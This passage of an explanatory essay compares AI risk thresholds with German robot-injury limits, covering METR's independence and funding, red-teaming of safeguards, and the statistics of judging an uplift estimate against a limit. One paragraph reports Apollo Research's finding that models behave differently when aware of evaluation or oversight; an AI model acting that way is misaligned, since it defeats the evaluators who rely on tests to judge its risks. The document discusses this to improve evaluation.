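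When a committee of British MPs asked about the evidence that Anthropic had redacted from METR's report, the company refused to provide it. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, accepted in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". METR therefore provides an outside check on Anthropic's work, but other researchers cannot fully check METR's results without the redacted evidence.

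Outsiders have more freedom with models that anyone can download. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its past assessments, including tests of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR ran without company involvement. Such testing is much closer to what happened in Magdeburg, but it can't cover models that companies use internally and have not released.

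### Who pays the second laboratory

METR takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that this does not make METR independent. METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify METR, and adds that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. One member of METR's autumn team had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague with no conflict of interest to review that person's work.

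The robot researchers had close ties too. The same insurers paid for the Mainz and Magdeburg studies, and the two laboratories' journal papers shared an author. But German accident insurers collect contributions from employers and pay when a worker gets hurt, so they have a financial reason to want limits that prevent injuries. They also don't depend on any single robot maker.

Anthropic seems to want something similar. It pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, but *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company considers pooled or government funding better. Anthropic planned to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support such evaluators. Pooled funding would carry over from robots quite easily, because it doesn't depend on the type or scale of the harm.

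Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also draws many of its principles from independent auditing in other high-stakes industries. It proposes that a developer state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or disprove. Borrowing a procedure like this is easier to justify than borrowing another industry's numerical limit.

### Where the comparison breaks

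Representatives of the nuclear and aviation industries discussed AI thresholds with AI developers and researchers at the Paris AI Action Summit in 2025. Under the heading "Beware the analogy", OECD.AI's *Insights from the AI Action Summit* reports that participants pointed out that AI systems keep changing, have many uses and offer little data on past incidents. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people started to discuss thresholds for it. The nuclear example shows that regulators can start early, but not that their first numbers will be any good. The comparison with robots has four further problems.

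**A limit based on harm to people can remain in use when the technology changes.** A robot limit describes what a person can take, and human tissue stays much the same, so a new robot only has to pass the existing test. AI models change within months, and the laboratory trial of novices tested models that were already out of date when its results appeared. A limit on extra fraud losses would still be usable when a new model came out, though developers would have to test the new model.

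Evaluators can shorten the delay by repeating a standard exercise. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which METR assessed internal AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI within four weeks. METR designed the pilot to be repeated periodically. Faster testing solves only part of the problem, because the link between a test score and actual harm also changes as criminals and defenders adapt.

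**A robot doesn't look for ways round a limit, but a misuser does.** Suppose a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests. If someone makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

Unlike a worker who bumps into a robot by accident, someone attacking an AI system deliberately looks for weaknesses. The best response is to pay skilled people to try to break AI safeguards, as security engineers do with locks. The useful result is the best attack they find and how long it took, rather than the average. Developers can reasonably compare safeguards this way, though failing to find an attack doesn't prove that none exists.

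A model can also undermine a test. Apollo Research says its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models behave differently when they are aware of evaluation or oversight. The robot equivalent would be an arm that brakes gently only when it hits a measuring device. Evaluators can look for this behavior in a model's written reasoning, which is one reason Transluce negotiated access to that reasoning. But they can't assume a model will always write down its reasons.

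**Catastrophe is much rarer than pain**, so a record without one is weak evidence that the risk is low. By the same formula used for bruises, we would need about 3,000 years without a disaster to be 95% confident, from experience alone, that the yearly chance of one is below one in 1,000.

Aviation has a similar problem, since no manufacturer can fly a new aircraft for a billion hours before selling it. Engineers instead test the parts and combine their failure rates. Models of cyberattacks use the same approach, with a separate estimate for each stage. This works well for cybercrime, where researchers can compare some of the estimates with losses that happen every day. It works less well for engineered epidemics, because nobody has measured failure rates for most of the steps.

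Researchers roughly estimate, from measurements, that bruising begins at about three times the pain threshold. No similar figure exists for the gap between a harmless task and a disaster, such as between growing cells in a laboratory and causing an epidemic, and no ethical experiment could provide one.

A stand-in test can still be informative if attackers need the skill it tests. If novices with AI fail to grow ordinary cells, they will probably fail at harder work with a dangerous virus. Pain limits are similar in that a contact that doesn't hurt is unlikely to bruise, even though most painful contacts leave no mark.

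This supports using harmless tasks to show that a model is safe, as long as an attacker can't get around the missing skill. An attacker might pay a trained biologist, for example, and a trial of novices gives little information about experts. Success at the harmless task also doesn't show how dangerous a model is. Developers then have to rely on expert estimates for the rest of the path to harm, which can differ by a factor of 200 or more.

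### An uplift of 1.4 against a limit of 2

Even if a harmless task were a perfect stand-in, someone would still have to decide how to treat an uncertain result. Suppose a company promises not to release a model whose uplift exceeds 2, then runs a trial and finds an uplift of 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 2.9. These numbers are invented but close to the pooled result of the 2026 laboratory trial.

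The limit lies between the central estimate of 1.4 and the upper bound of 2.9. If the rule refers only to "the uplift", the company can claim to have followed the rule whether it releases the model or holds it back.

We can also estimate the chance that the true uplift is above 2. Ratios behave more symmetrically as logarithms, so we first find the standard error on that scale:

$$s = \frac{\ln(2.9/0.7)}{2 \times 1.96} \approx 0.36.$$

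The limit is then $\ln(2/1.4)/s \approx 1$ standard error above the estimate. If we had no earlier reason to favour any particular uplift, the chance that the true value is above 2 is about 16%. This is more informative than a pass or fail result, but someone still has to decide whether 16% is too high.

The two simple rules make different mistakes. The table shows how often each would be wrong if the company ran many trials as precise as this one.

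| Rule | This trial | A model with no uplift fails | A model with an uplift of 2.5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate must be below 2 | Pass | About 3% of the time | About 27% of the time |
| Upper bound must be below 2 | Fail | About 52% of the time | About 0.5% of the time |

The first rule would let through more than a quarter of models that are clearly over the limit. The second would stop about half of all models that give no help. A statistician can calculate these error rates, but choosing between the rules means weighing the harm from releasing a dangerous model against the harm from delaying a useful one.

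With four times as many people in the trial, the standard error would halve, and a model with no uplift would fail the stricter rule only about 3% of the time. The stricter rule therefore gives a company a reason to pay for a larger trial, while the first rule encourages it to stop as soon as a small trial produces a low number. For severe harms, the upper bound seems the better default if the company can run a trial large enough for a harmless model to pass.

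Robot researchers also have to choose whether to base limits on fitted values or on the lower ends of confidence intervals. The Magdeburg team used the fitted values, so its proposed limits don't allow for the uncertainty in the estimates.

Anthropic ran into the problem with its own limit, a twofold acceleration of AI research. The public version of its August 2026 report put the factor below two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate only just below two, which it called more likely too high than too low, but that it also said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

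METR later used benchmark scores to estimate that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny. The central estimate is again below two and the upper bound is above it. By the same rough calculation as before, the chance that the true figure exceeds two is nearly 40%. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave central estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the result also depends on the choice of method. Anthropic could reduce this discretion by publishing in advance which method it will use and which figure it will compare with two.
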